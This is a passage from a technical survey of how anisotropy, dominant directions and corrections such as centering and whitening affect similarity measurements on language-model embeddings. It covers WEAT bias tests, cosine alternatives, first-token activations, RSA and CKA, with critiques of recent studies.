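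For the five transformers, Ono and colleagues averaged each word's last-layer vectors over up to 20 sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They estimated the whitening matrix once per model from up to 100,000 samples. These samples were vocabulary entries for GloVe and word2vec, and WikiText-103 sentences for the transformers.

Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in the race tests, while the gains were most common in the two tests with flowers and instruments. Some individual results show what these counts include:

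| Model and test | d before | d after | p before | p after | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, instruments and weapons | −0.87 | 1.05 | 0.9993 | 0.00001 | Gained |
| GPT-2, science and arts by gender | −0.54 | 0.81 | 0.853 | 0.053 | Unchanged |
| BERT, names by race (second test) | 1.19 | 0.31 | 0.00001 | 0.189 | Lost |
| SimCSE-BERT, names by race (first test) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.022 | 0.100 | Lost |
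| SimCSE-BERT, mental and physical illness | 0.96 | 1.38 | 0.052 | 0.002 | Gained |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa, instruments and weapons | 1.47 | 0.15 | 0.00001 | 0.299 | Lost |

The p-values are one-sided, so GPT-2's original 0.9993 means that almost every random division gave a larger test statistic. The original vectors therefore had a strong association between instruments and pleasantness in the wrong direction, rather than no association, and whitening reversed it.

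A count of changes in significance includes small shifts that cross the threshold and misses some large shifts that don't. The two SimCSE-BERT results count as changes although d moved by less than 0.5, while GPT-2's result for science and arts counts as unchanged although d moved by 1.35. The effect looks larger when judged by the size of the shifts, since d moved by more than 0.5 in 30 of the 70 results.

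The next table shows these changes alongside results on two benchmarks of human similarity ratings, WordSim-353 for word pairs and STS-B for sentence pairs. The benchmark columns give rank correlations before and after whitening.

| Model | Mean cosine before | Changes in significance | Average shift in d | WordSim-353 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 5 | 1.05 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
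| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.536 → 0.532 | 0.845 → 0.811 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.560 → 0.599 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.707 → 0.684 |

RoBERTa is highly anisotropic, and whitening changed its effect sizes almost as much as BERT's, although only one test changed significance. Word2vec's mean cosine was close to zero, yet its effect sizes changed slightly more than RoBERTa's. Mean cosine is thus a poor guide to how much whitening will change a WEAT result, which makes sense because WEAT mostly cancels the common mean.

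### Is a changed result a corrected one?

The human ratings support whitening for GPT-2. After whitening, its correlation with WordSim-353 more than doubled, and its score on SimLex-999 rose from 0.097 to 0.411. Before whitening, its cosine similarities correlated so weakly with human ratings that a bias measurement based on them deserves little trust. RoBERTa, BERT and GloVe also improved on both word benchmarks.

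The evidence is weaker elsewhere. STS-B scores fell significantly in word2vec, BERT and both SimCSE models, and neither SimCSE model improved significantly on word pairs. Word2vec's scores fell on two of the three benchmarks. Word2vec and the two SimCSE models account for six of the 12 associations that disappeared after whitening. Whitening did not clearly make these models' vectors better at representing similarity, so there is little reason to prefer the new results to the old ones.

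Ono and colleagues also argue that because people reliably associate flowers and instruments with pleasantness, the absence of this association in the original vectors was probably a distortion. But Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to replicate a range of associations known from human tests, including racial ones. If agreement with those tests shows that a measurement is right, the gains for instruments support whitening, but the losses for names count against it, and SimCSE-RoBERTa's loss of the instruments effect would also be an error. Ono and colleagues did not compare whitened scores with human association data, which would be the natural way to settle this.

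Word frequency could explain why the race tests lost so many effects. If the African-American names are rarer in the training text, a direction that tracks frequency would separate the two sets of names, and the raw score would mix frequency with pleasantness. Whitening reduces the weight of such a direction. Repeating the tests with names of matched frequency would test this explanation. Counting the losses also overstates the evidence, because two of the three race tests give nearly identical scores in most of the models.

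For the transformers, the whitening may fit poorly because Ono and colleagues estimated the mean and covariance from sentences but applied them to vectors of single words. Word vectors averaged over 20 contexts can have a different mean and different variances, so whitening may not make them isotropic. The near-zero mean cosines after whitening were measured on random samples of WikiText-103, not on the words in the tests. Ono and colleagues also tested only one ridge constant, 0.001.

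Comparing whitening with centering and standardization would help identify the cause of each change. If GPT-2's reversed effect also turned positive after standardization, a few rogue coordinates would be the likely cause. If it turned positive only after full whitening, the result would depend on giving weak directions as much weight as strong ones, which is harder to justify. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting the original and whitened scores together, and they warn against citing the effects lost after whitening as evidence that models are less biased.

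### When another measure beats cosine

Researchers can change the similarity measure instead of the vectors. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compares nineteen measures, including cosine, on nineteen encoders, meaning any models that turn a sentence into a vector. The encoders had 22 million to 7 billion parameters. Some were trained to produce sentence vectors, and others were ordinary language models. The seven datasets covered sentence similarity, paraphrases and whether one sentence implies another.

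Parupudi measured how much of an encoder's total variance belongs to the single coordinate with the highest variance. Nine encoders had a share above 1%, which Parupudi calls crowded, and ten were below it. The scores are average rank correlations with the human labels:

| | Crowded encoders | Well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Gain from the best alternative | 0.055 | 0.001 |
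| Cosine after deleting ten dominant directions | 0.417 | 0.588 |
| Remaining gain from the best alternative | about 0.007 | near 0 |

The best alternatives to cosine limit the influence of a single large coordinate. Rank correlation gained 0.053 on crowded encoders. Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences, gained 0.028. Euclidean distance, which squares the differences, was slightly worse than cosine.

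Across the nineteen encoders, the top coordinate's share of the variance predicted the gain from the best alternative with a rank correlation of 0.86. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, where one coordinate accounted for 41% of the variance. Mean cosine was a weaker predictor, with a linear correlation of 0.69.

As with the rogue dimensions of GPT-2, a large variance harms the ranking more than a large mean. E5-large has a mean cosine of 0.70, but its top coordinate has only 0.2% of the variance, and no alternative gave a useful improvement. Qwen2.5-7B has a lower mean cosine, 0.57, but its top coordinate has 15% of the variance, and the best alternative gained 0.067. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports mean cosines in recent small models from 0.491 for an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B to 0.997 for Gemma-3-1B, but these values are not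 enough to tell which of the models rank sentences badly.

To test whether the dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi deleted them. On crowded encoders, deleting one direction reduced the advantage of the alternatives by 38%, deleting five by 76% and deleting ten by 87%. Deleting ten random directions reduced it by only 10%, which rules out that any loss of dimensions would have the same effect.

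Deleting the directions also worked better than switching measures. It raised cosine's score on the crowded encoders to 0.417, while the best alternative measure on the original vectors reached about 0.379. But deletion closed only a third of the gap to the well-spread encoders. Most of that gap probably comes from what the encoders learned, since nearly all the well-spread ones were trained in a way that makes cosine match meaning.

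On the well-spread encoders, deletion lowered the scores slightly, so the deleted directions contained some useful information. The dominant directions of very anisotropic vectors can also be useful. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, studied encoders that receive an instruction along with the text. On the same Wikipedia texts, gte-Qwen2 had an average IsoScore of 0.005 with instructions for classification and 0.078 with instructions for sentence similarity. Classification nevertheless worked almost as well with only 8 of the 3,584 coordinates as with all of them. A few directions probably dominate the classification embeddings because they separate the classes, in which case deleting them would make classification worse. Because isotropy varies with the instruction, a check of an encoder's geometry is valid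 only for the instruction used in the check.

For encoders trained to represent similarity, corrections may matter little. *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space* (2026) treats the concepts a person names in sequence as a path through an embedding model's space. In a preliminary check with OpenAI's model, whitening barely changed the correlations between measures of these paths. This is reassuring for conclusions about how the measures relate, but the measures themselves could still have changed together.

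### An earlier case: finding translations

Hämmerl and colleagues had found a similar divide between raw and tuned models in 2023. They used the Tatoeba benchmark, in which a model must find a sentence's translation by cosine similarity. The benchmark pairs English with 36 other languages and has up to 1,000 sentences per language. They averaged the token vectors from layer 8 and compared XLM-R, a multilingual model without special training for sentences, with a version tuned on translations.

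| Model and correction | Mean cosine | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.92 | 50.4% |
| XLM-R without coordinate 588 | | 53.0% |
| XLM-R without 18 large coordinates | 0.47 | 60.1% |
| XLM-R, whitened | 0.00 | 70.0% |
| Tuned model | 0.35 | 85.2% |
| Tuned model, whitened | 0.00 | 87.4% |

Coordinate 588 accounted for most of XLM-R's mean cosine, but deleting it improved accuracy by less than three points, probably because the coordinate mostly raised all the similarities by similar amounts. Whitening raised accuracy by almost 20 points because it also changed the variances and correlations of the other coordinates.

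The improvement was uneven across languages. Arabic and Bengali gained more than 20 points from a related correction that centers each cluster of vectors separately and removes its dominant directions, while German gained about five. In plots of the original vectors, the Arabic and Bengali sentences hardly overlapped with the English ones. Part of the problem for those languages was probably that their mean vectors differed from the English one, which made sentences in the same language look alike regardless of meaning.

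For the tuned model, whitening helped with translations but slightly reduced agreement with human similarity ratings on all four cross-lingual tests, for example from 0.772 to 0.745 for Arabic and English. Hämmerl and colleagues computed the corrections from the test sentences, which a search engine could not do for queries it had not yet received.

### Averaging brings in the first token

When researchers average token vectors into one vector per word or sentence, a single token with massive activations can dominate the average. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found this problem while comparing concepts in several open models. In the models that read from left to right, averaging over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs. The cause was a single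 early token, so Cárdenas Piepereit excluded position 0 from the averages.

In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, the first token's vector is about 93 times as long as an ordinary one, so it dominates the average of a sentence's token vectors. If the ordinary vectors are independent and have no common mean, the averages for two unrelated 20-token sentences have a cosine of about 0.998. A text would need about 8,600 tokens for the others to contribute as much to the squared length as the first.

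When Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary entry of Llama 2 7B at the start of a text, 99.65% of them triggered massive activations. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map pushes nearly all tokens toward the direction that the later block amplifies.

The right remedy depends on whether the model puts a start marker in position 0. Leaving out that position is harmless in models with a marker, such as Llama and, according to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), Mistral. In models without one, such as Qwen, leaving it out removes the first piece of the text, which may be the whole word being measured. Putting the same neutral text before every word avoids that loss.

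Excluding the first token made the scores usable, but it did not guarantee that they reflected meaning. Cárdenas Piepereit compared 12 pairs of synonyms with random pairs. In the middle layers of three of the four models, the synonyms were not significantly more similar than the random pairs. In one layer of Phi-3-mini, synonyms had an average cosine of 0.689, compared with 0.805 for random pairs. Mistral-7B was the only model in which synonyms were significantly more similar in every layer tested. With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a weak effect.

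Averaging token vectors can also make the result depend on text length. The first token's vector has a weight of 1/n in the average of n tokens, so the massive coordinates are smaller in the averages of longer texts. Across texts of different lengths, this creates variance along a single direction. This may be one reason GPT-2, whose tokens Parupudi averaged, is such an outlier among the nineteen encoders. It cannot explain the high variance shares of the Qwen2.5 models, for which Parupudi used only the last token.

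### Longer texts look more alike

Text length affects cosine even without massive activations. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, modeled the tokens of a text as independent draws from a cloud with mean μ and total variance T. Averaging n tokens keeps the mean but divides the variance by n. For two unrelated texts with m and n tokens, the expected cosine is therefore about

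$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{T}{m\lVert\mu\rVert^2}}\;\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{T}{n\lVert\mu\rVert^2}}}$$

Suppose two random tokens have an average cosine of 0.5, so T equals ‖μ‖². Two unrelated texts then have a cosine of 0.83 if each has 5 tokens, and 0.98 if each has 50. This increase with length disappears if the common mean is zero, and it is small if the mean is so large that even single tokens have cosines near 1. Real texts should follow the formula only roughly, because tokens from the same text share a topic, and the variance due to topic does not average out.

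Mitra and Kumar looked for the effect in claims that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. They used 164 problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and measured how much closer the other solutions were to the Python one than to each other. In four code models, the ratio between the shortest and longest token counts explained 52% to 75% of the variance in this score. For translated sentences in Mistral-7B, the ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity between English and French sentences, and 33% between English and German.

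Mitra and Kumar conclude that Python seems central because its programs have the fewest tokens. But their formula implies that Python should look remote, because a short program's average contains more noise, which should lower its cosine with other programs. The formula does predict the correlation they found, because Python's disadvantage shrinks as the programs become more equal in length. Length can therefore explain why the score varies from problem to problem, but not why Python would be closer than other languages on average.

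The first token could also produce the same correlation in another way. Suppose the ordinary tokens in the LLaMA2-7B example have a common mean of length 20, at a right angle to the first token's vector. If the other differences between tokens average out, a text of 50 tokens and one of 200 have a cosine of 0.82, while two texts of equal length have a cosine of 1. The first token makes up a smaller share of the longer text's average, so the two averages point in different directions. Three of the four code models are versions of CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2, and the scores come from the middle layers, where massive activations are strongest.

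When Mitra and Kumar replaced cosine with CKA on tokens that occur in both programs, the variance explained by length and two other text properties fell from 72% to 13% in CodeLlama-7B, and the relation with length became negative. The switch dropped the averaging, centered the vectors and kept only the shared tokens, all at once. Recomputing the cosines without the first token, and then with the same number of tokens from each program, would separate the two explanations.

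## Comparing whole spaces across models and languages

RSA and CKA are the standard methods for comparing whole spaces. They measure how similarly two models arrange the same items, so the models' coordinates need not match. Both can avoid the effect of a common mean, but a few directions of very high variance can still determine the score.

### RSA and CKA step by step

RSA has three steps:

1. Compute the dissimilarity of every pair of items in the first space, for example their Euclidean distance or one minus their cosine. For n items, this gives n(n − 1)/2 numbers.
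2. Do the same in the second space.
3. Correlate the two lists, usually by rank.

Suppose the distances between "dog" and "cat", "dog" and "truck", and "cat" and "truck" are 1, 4 and 5 in an English model, and the distances between the matching French words are 20, 50 and 70 in a French model. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1.

Linear CKA uses dot products instead of dissimilarities:

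1. Write the vectors of the two spaces as the rows of matrices X and Y, and center each set on its own mean.
2. Compute the dot products between all pairs of items in each space, which gives the tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
3. Treat each table as one long vector and take the cosine between them, a reading that *SOTAlign* (2026) derives:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

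CKA runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if either space is rotated or rescaled. It centers the vectors first, so a common mean cannot affect it. A common mean also has no effect on RSA with Euclidean distances, but it does affect RSA with cosines unless the researcher centers the vectors first.

### A few directions can decide the score

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, write CKA in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i of the first space and μₐ the variance along component a of the second. Let r²ᵢₐ be the squared correlation between the items' positions along those two components. Then

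$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,a} \lambda_i\,\mu_a\,r_{ia}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_a \mu_a^2}}$$

CKA weights each pair of components, one from each model, by the product of their variances. Suppose models A and B each represent four sentences with two coordinates. In both models, the first coordinate is +10 for long sentences and −10 for short ones. The second is +1 or −1 and encodes sentiment in A but something unrelated in B. The variances are 100 and 1, so CKA is 100²/(100² + 1²) = 0.9999, although the models share only the length coordinate. A third model that shares only the sentiment coordinate with A, and whose large coordinate encodes something unrelated, has a CKA of 0.0001 with A.

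Using ranks can reduce this effect. RSA with Euclidean distances gives A and B a score of only 0.5. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, removes the variances altogether, so every direction counts equally, as after whitening, including directions that contain only noise.

The formula also gives the score to expect from unrelated spaces. In that case r² averages 1/(n − 1), and CKA is about

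$$\frac{\sqrt{PR_X\,PR_Y}}{n-1}$$

where the participation ratios are those of the sample. With 1,012 items, pure noise has an expected CKA of about 0.43 in 768 dimensions and 0.80 in 4,096. If one direction has nearly all the variance in each space, the expected score is only 0.001. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore recommends an unbiased version of CKA, which is near zero for unrelated spaces. With the standard version, two scores are hard to compare unless the spaces have similar spectra or the researcher also reports the score for shuffled items.

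### Translations and random sentence pairs

These methods are often applied to multilingual models, because a model that represents a sentence and its translation similarly may be able to apply in one language what it learned in another. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on English and Finnish, with translated sentence pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training data.

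The cosine between a sentence and its translation rose quickly between layers 4 and 6, stayed high through the middle layers and dropped after layer 22. The cosine between random English and Finnish sentences followed the same curve, so the high cosine between translations is not enough to conclude that the middle layers represent meaning independently of language. Translations were still more similar than random pairs, but this was true even in an untrained model, perhaps because names and other shared tokens appear in both languages.

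A weighted version of CCA gave clearer evidence, peaking at about 0.7 in all four trained models, well above its values for shuffled pairs and for the untrained model. The peak did not depend on the amount of translated text, so the models seem to have developed a shared representation without it.

### Four measures that disagree

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compares four measures of sharing on 21 models from five families, using 1,012 sentences translated into ten languages.

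| Measure | Input | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Average vector of each sentence | Compares two languages' arrangements of the same sentences |
| Average neuron correlation (ANC) | Average vector of each sentence | Correlates each coordinate across translations, then averages the absolute values |
| Dominance (λ) | 10,000 tokens per language | Keeps the principal components with 98% of the variance, fits a normal distribution to each language and counts the tokens that fit another language better than their own |
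| Interlingual local overlap (ILO) | 10,000 tokens per language | Finds each token's five nearest neighbors by cosine and scores how many other languages they come from |

They also fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks, such as reading comprehension and topic classification, and tested it in up to nine other languages. The average result is the transfer score. The results for six of the models show how much the measures disagree:

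| Model | λ | ILO | CKA | ANC | Transfer | Components for 98% of variance | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 20 | 0.86 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.95 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3,477 | 0.99 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1,702 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.99 |
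| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 2 | 0.99 |

Measured by λ, the multilingual XGLM shares as little between languages as OPT, which was trained mostly on English. XGLM shares more than OPT by the other three measures, and its transfer score is much closer to BLOOM-7.1B's than to OPT's.

### High scores from a plane without language

Every model with a high λ needed only two components at the layer where λ peaked. The method always keeps at least two, so one may have been enough. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify a token's language, either from the plane spanned by the two components or from the discarded directions. In layers with a high λ, the probes performed at chance (about 10%) on the plane but reached 96% to 99% on the discarded directions.

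If ten languages have the same distribution in a plane, a token fits its own language best one time in ten, so λ is 0.90. The highest λ values, 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.89 for SmolLM3, are therefore about what a plane with no information about language would produce.

Holmström and colleagues conclude that language identity moves to the discarded directions, but it may not have moved. A new direction with enormous variance in some layer can push the language directions out of the top 98% of variance without changing them.

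The same collapse can look like a change in what a model has learned. Instruction tuning raised λ in BLOOM-560M from 0.21 to 0.84, while the number of components fell from 20 to 2. ILO rose only from 0.25 to 0.37. The languages may have become somewhat more mixed, but most of the rise in λ probably came from the collapse of the spectrum.

Mean cosine would not have revealed the problem. OPT-6.7B at layer 19 and Qwen3-8B at layer 14 both have 4,096 coordinates and a mean cosine of 0.99, but OPT needs 3,477 components and Qwen3 needs 2. After centering, OPT's cosines would reflect thousands of directions, while one or two directions would still dominate Qwen3's.

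Both of Qwen3's numbers would fit if every token's vector had a large component of varying size along one direction. Massive activations only at first tokens would fit the numbers less well. If one token in 30 had a vector at a right angle to the others, about 6% of random pairs would have a cosine near 0, and the mean cosine could not exceed about 0.94.

### Does the shared cone inflate CKA?

CKA varied little across the 21 models, from 0.58 to 0.73. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the direction that all the vectors share, which they say inflates CKA. But their formula first centers each language's vectors, which removes that direction's contribution to the mean. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives this as the purpose of centering.

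They also suggest that ANC did better because correlation subtracts each coordinate's mean, but CKA subtracts it too, and both measures used the same sentence vectors. The cause is probably unequal variance, because ANC in effect standardizes the coordinates and CKA does not.

The distribution of variance across dimensions could make CKA uninformative in two ways. In models like Qwen3, one direction may determine the score, and it may encode something as simple as sentence length, which translations tend to share. In models like OPT, the variance may be spread so widely that chance alone produces a high score. With this many sentences, noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions would score 0.80, higher than any of the 21 models. Recomputing CKA with shuffled sentences, and again without the leading components, would test both explanations.

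ILO uses cosine and could be sensitive to the common mean, so Holmström and colleagues recomputed it after centering. The peak score changed by 0.003 on average and by 0.010 at most. When they used sentence averages instead of tokens, it changed by up to 0.127, with the largest changes in some of the most anisotropic models. This check tests the effect of the common mean but not of a dominant direction.

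### Which measure predicts transfer

The table shows how well each measure predicted the transfer score across the 21 models. The last column reports a test of whether the relation also holds among models of the same family.

| Measure | Rank correlation | With model size held constant | Tasks with a significant correlation | p within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
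| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

Only ILO passed every test. The 21 models are weaker evidence than 21 independent models would be, because models in the same family share an architecture and training data. Without the five OPT models, ILO's correlation falls to 0.78 and ANC's to 0.64. Predicting transfer well also does not prove that a measure captures sharing, since varied training data could improve both transfer and the measure's score.

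Qwen3 and SmolLM3 transferred best but were also among the most anisotropic models, so anisotropy did not prevent good transfer.

### The emotion table that matched no other

In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong used RSA to compare how models arrange 21 emotions, such as "afraid", "calm" and "proud". The study covered the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each emotion, Jeong averaged the hidden states at the last token of short passages, then subtracted the mean of the 21 averages from each one. The cosines for the 210 pairs of emotions form each model's table.

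The tables for the instruction-tuned versions of five models had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 with one another. The table for the base version of the sixth model, Gemma-3-1B, had a correlation of only about 0.20 with all the others, including the one for its own instruction-tuned version. The base version's anisotropy was 0.997, and Jeong concluded that anisotropy above about 0.95 makes such comparisons unreliable.

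Jeong first tried to correct for anisotropy by subtracting a baseline from each table and dividing by the table's standard deviation. The paper explains why this cannot work. Replacing every entry x with (x − a)/b, where b is positive, keeps the entries in the same order, so the rank correlation stays the same. Ordinary correlation does not change either, because it already subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. An effective correction has to change the vectors before their cosines are computed.

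However, the emotion vectors had already undergone one such correction, centering. Jeong measured anisotropy on the raw hidden states of 20 neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday", but computed the tables from the centered emotion vectors. The value of 0.997 reflects a common mean that centering had largely removed, so it does not explain the low correlations. Elsewhere in the study, tables correlated strongly despite large differences in anisotropy. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 had anisotropy values of 0.848 and 0.627, and their tables correlated at 0.81.

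Unequal variance is a more likely cause. The cosines in Gemma's table had a standard deviation of 0.333, compared with less than 0.13 in the five other base models. For random vectors, the standard deviation is about 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio, so 0.333 would correspond to a PR of 9 and 0.13 to about 59. These estimates are rough because real similarities between emotions also widen the spread. Jeong describes a wide spread as a sign that a model distinguishes emotions well, but the model the paper calls immature has the widest spread.

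Rounding may also have contributed. Jeong ran the models in a 16-bit format, and Gemma's values became invalid from about layer 12 onward. Between 16,384 and 32,768, this format can represent only multiples of 16, so a coordinate of that size could add rounding errors larger than the real differences between emotions. Jeong used layer 9, where the values were still valid, and recommends repeating the measurement in another format.

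The choice of layer is a further weakness. For each model, Jeong picked the layer where the 21 centered vectors had the lowest mean cosine, assuming that the emotions are farthest apart there. But centered vectors sum to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their mean cosine is always −1/20 = −0.05, the lowest possible value, however they are arranged. Even two tight clusters of 10 and 11 emotions on opposite sides of the origin would give −0.048. The criterion therefore mostly finds layers where the vectors have similar lengths.

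The high correlations among the other models could arise because the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions dominates every table, even if the models arrange the emotions within each group differently. Removing the leading component from each model's vectors would show how much agreement remains.

### Shuffling labels inside the same cone

A baseline with the same anisotropy can show whether a match between spaces goes beyond what the shape of the point cloud alone would produce. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) used such a baseline to study whether instructions can rearrange a model's concepts. They gave models a new order for the days of the week and asked questions such as which day comes two steps after Monday. For each day, they averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompts, then compared the cosine distances between days with the number of steps between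 them in the new cycle.

In the raw vectors of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the average cosine was 0.986 between neighbors in the new order and 0.979 between neighbors in the normal order. The difference was obvious after centering, when the rank correlation was 0.84 with the new order and −0.04 with the normal order. When the prompt gave the normal order instead, the correlations were −0.10 with the new order and 0.87 with the normal order.

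To test significance, David and Fomin kept the vectors fixed and shuffled their day labels 2,000 times for each of ten new orders of the days. Shuffling preserves the vectors' mean, lengths and angles exactly and removes only their link to the order. The real labels did significantly better than the shuffled ones for all ten orders. The same was true for months, clock hours, zodiac signs and musical notes, and for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another kind of baseline uses random vectors with a matching spectrum.

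With seven items, the test's p-value cannot be expected to fall below about 0.003. A cycle is the same from any starting point and in either direction, so 14 of the 5,040 possible orders give the same cycle. For concepts with twelve items, this limit is negligible.

Shuffled labels control for the shape of the cloud but not for other properties that follow the order of the days. If a dominant direction encoded a day's position in the prompt's list, the real labels would beat the shuffled ones even if the model did not represent a cycle. Against this, David and Fomin point out that the first and last days lie close together in the hidden states, although they are farthest apart in the list. The seven averages also had a participation ratio of about 4, so no single direction determined the result.

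### Dropping the leading components

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) removed leading components to check a comparison between models and human brains. Parra trained 25 small GPT-2 models, five on each of five kinds of text: English children's stories, Python, C, assembly and machine code. Parra then used RSA to compare the models' hidden states for 243 English sentences with brain scans of people reading the same sentences.

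| Training text | Original | Centered | Without 1 component | Without 3 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English stories | 0.139 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| Best code corpus | 0.070 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| None (random weights) | 0.072 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.026 |

The models trained on stories stayed ahead throughout, as Parra reports. But centering alone cut their score almost in half and reduced their lead over the best code models from 0.069 to 0.026. Removing three components reduced the lead further, to 0.012. Much of the original lead therefore came from the common mean and the leading components. Parra's other analyses, which predict brain activity from the hidden states, provide separate evidence that English has an advantage on these sentences.

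The models trained on machine code show how a few directions can produce a high CKA. Models trained from different random starting points had an average CKA of 0.86 with one another, nearly as high as the 0.90 of the story models, but their participation ratio was only about 3. The Python models had a participation ratio of up to 41 and a CKA of 0.71. The high CKA between machine-code models thus required similarity in little more than about three directions, and it did not make them more similar to the brain data for these sentences.

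### Are learned dictionaries stable?

The common mean can also make separately trained tools look more alike than they are. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and describes each hidden state as a combination of a few of them. Two training runs often produce different dictionaries, so it is hard to know which directions are real features of the model. In 2025, Fel and colleagues tried to solve this problem with archetypal autoencoders, which keep each direction close to a weighted average of typical data points. These dictionaries agreed much better across runs.

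Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found two problems with this evidence. One was that cosine similarity was computed on uncentered vectors. The typical points, found by a clustering algorithm, had a mean cosine of 0.362 in a middle layer of Pythia-160M and 0.002 after centering. In an image model, the mean fell from 0.298 to −0.001. Any two dictionaries that stay near these points will therefore look somewhat similar. Fel and colleagues describe standardizing the data, which would have prevented this, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the published code.

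The more serious problem was that all runs started from the same dictionary, so their distance was zero before training began. Brzozowski and Chung centered the data and compared pairs of runs on Pythia-160M. They matched the directions of the two dictionaries and averaged the cosine distances:

| Autoencoder | Distance between runs |
|---|---|
| Standard, random start | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 |
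| Standard, shared start | 0.112 |

When the runs shared a starting point, the standard autoencoder was more stable than the archetypal one. In a longer experiment with different random starts and a slightly different measure, the archetypal runs ended about 0.35 apart and the standard runs about 0.17. The shared starting point therefore explains the stability better than the archetypal constraint does. Centering made the distances meaningful, but centering alone would not have exposed this problem.

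Brzozowski and Chung recommend centering rather than standardization because they consider the coordinate system of the hidden states arbitrary. This claim is too strong for trained transformers, where dominant directions often lie along single coordinates. After centering alone, two dictionaries could still look alike because their directions share a dominant coordinate.

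## When the correction produces the structure

A correction can also create the geometry that a researcher then reports as a finding. If vectors are equally long after centering, their mean pairwise cosine depends only on how many there are. Whitening a small set of vectors with its own covariance makes all its points equally far apart, regardless of what the model has learned.

### What centering guarantees

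Take K vectors, subtract their mean and call the results v₁ to v_K. They sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_k v_k \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_k \lVert v_k\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} v_j\cdot v_k$$

If every centered vector has length r, the first sum is Kr². The second has K(K − 1) terms, each equal to r² times a cosine. Dividing by r²K(K − 1) gives

$$\text{mean cosine} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

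Four centered vectors of equal length therefore always have a mean cosine of −1/3, even in very different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Cosines of the six pairs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical vectors opposite two others | 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1/3 | 0.94 |
| Corners of a square | 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1 | −1/3 | 0.47 |
| Corners of a regular tetrahedron | all −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

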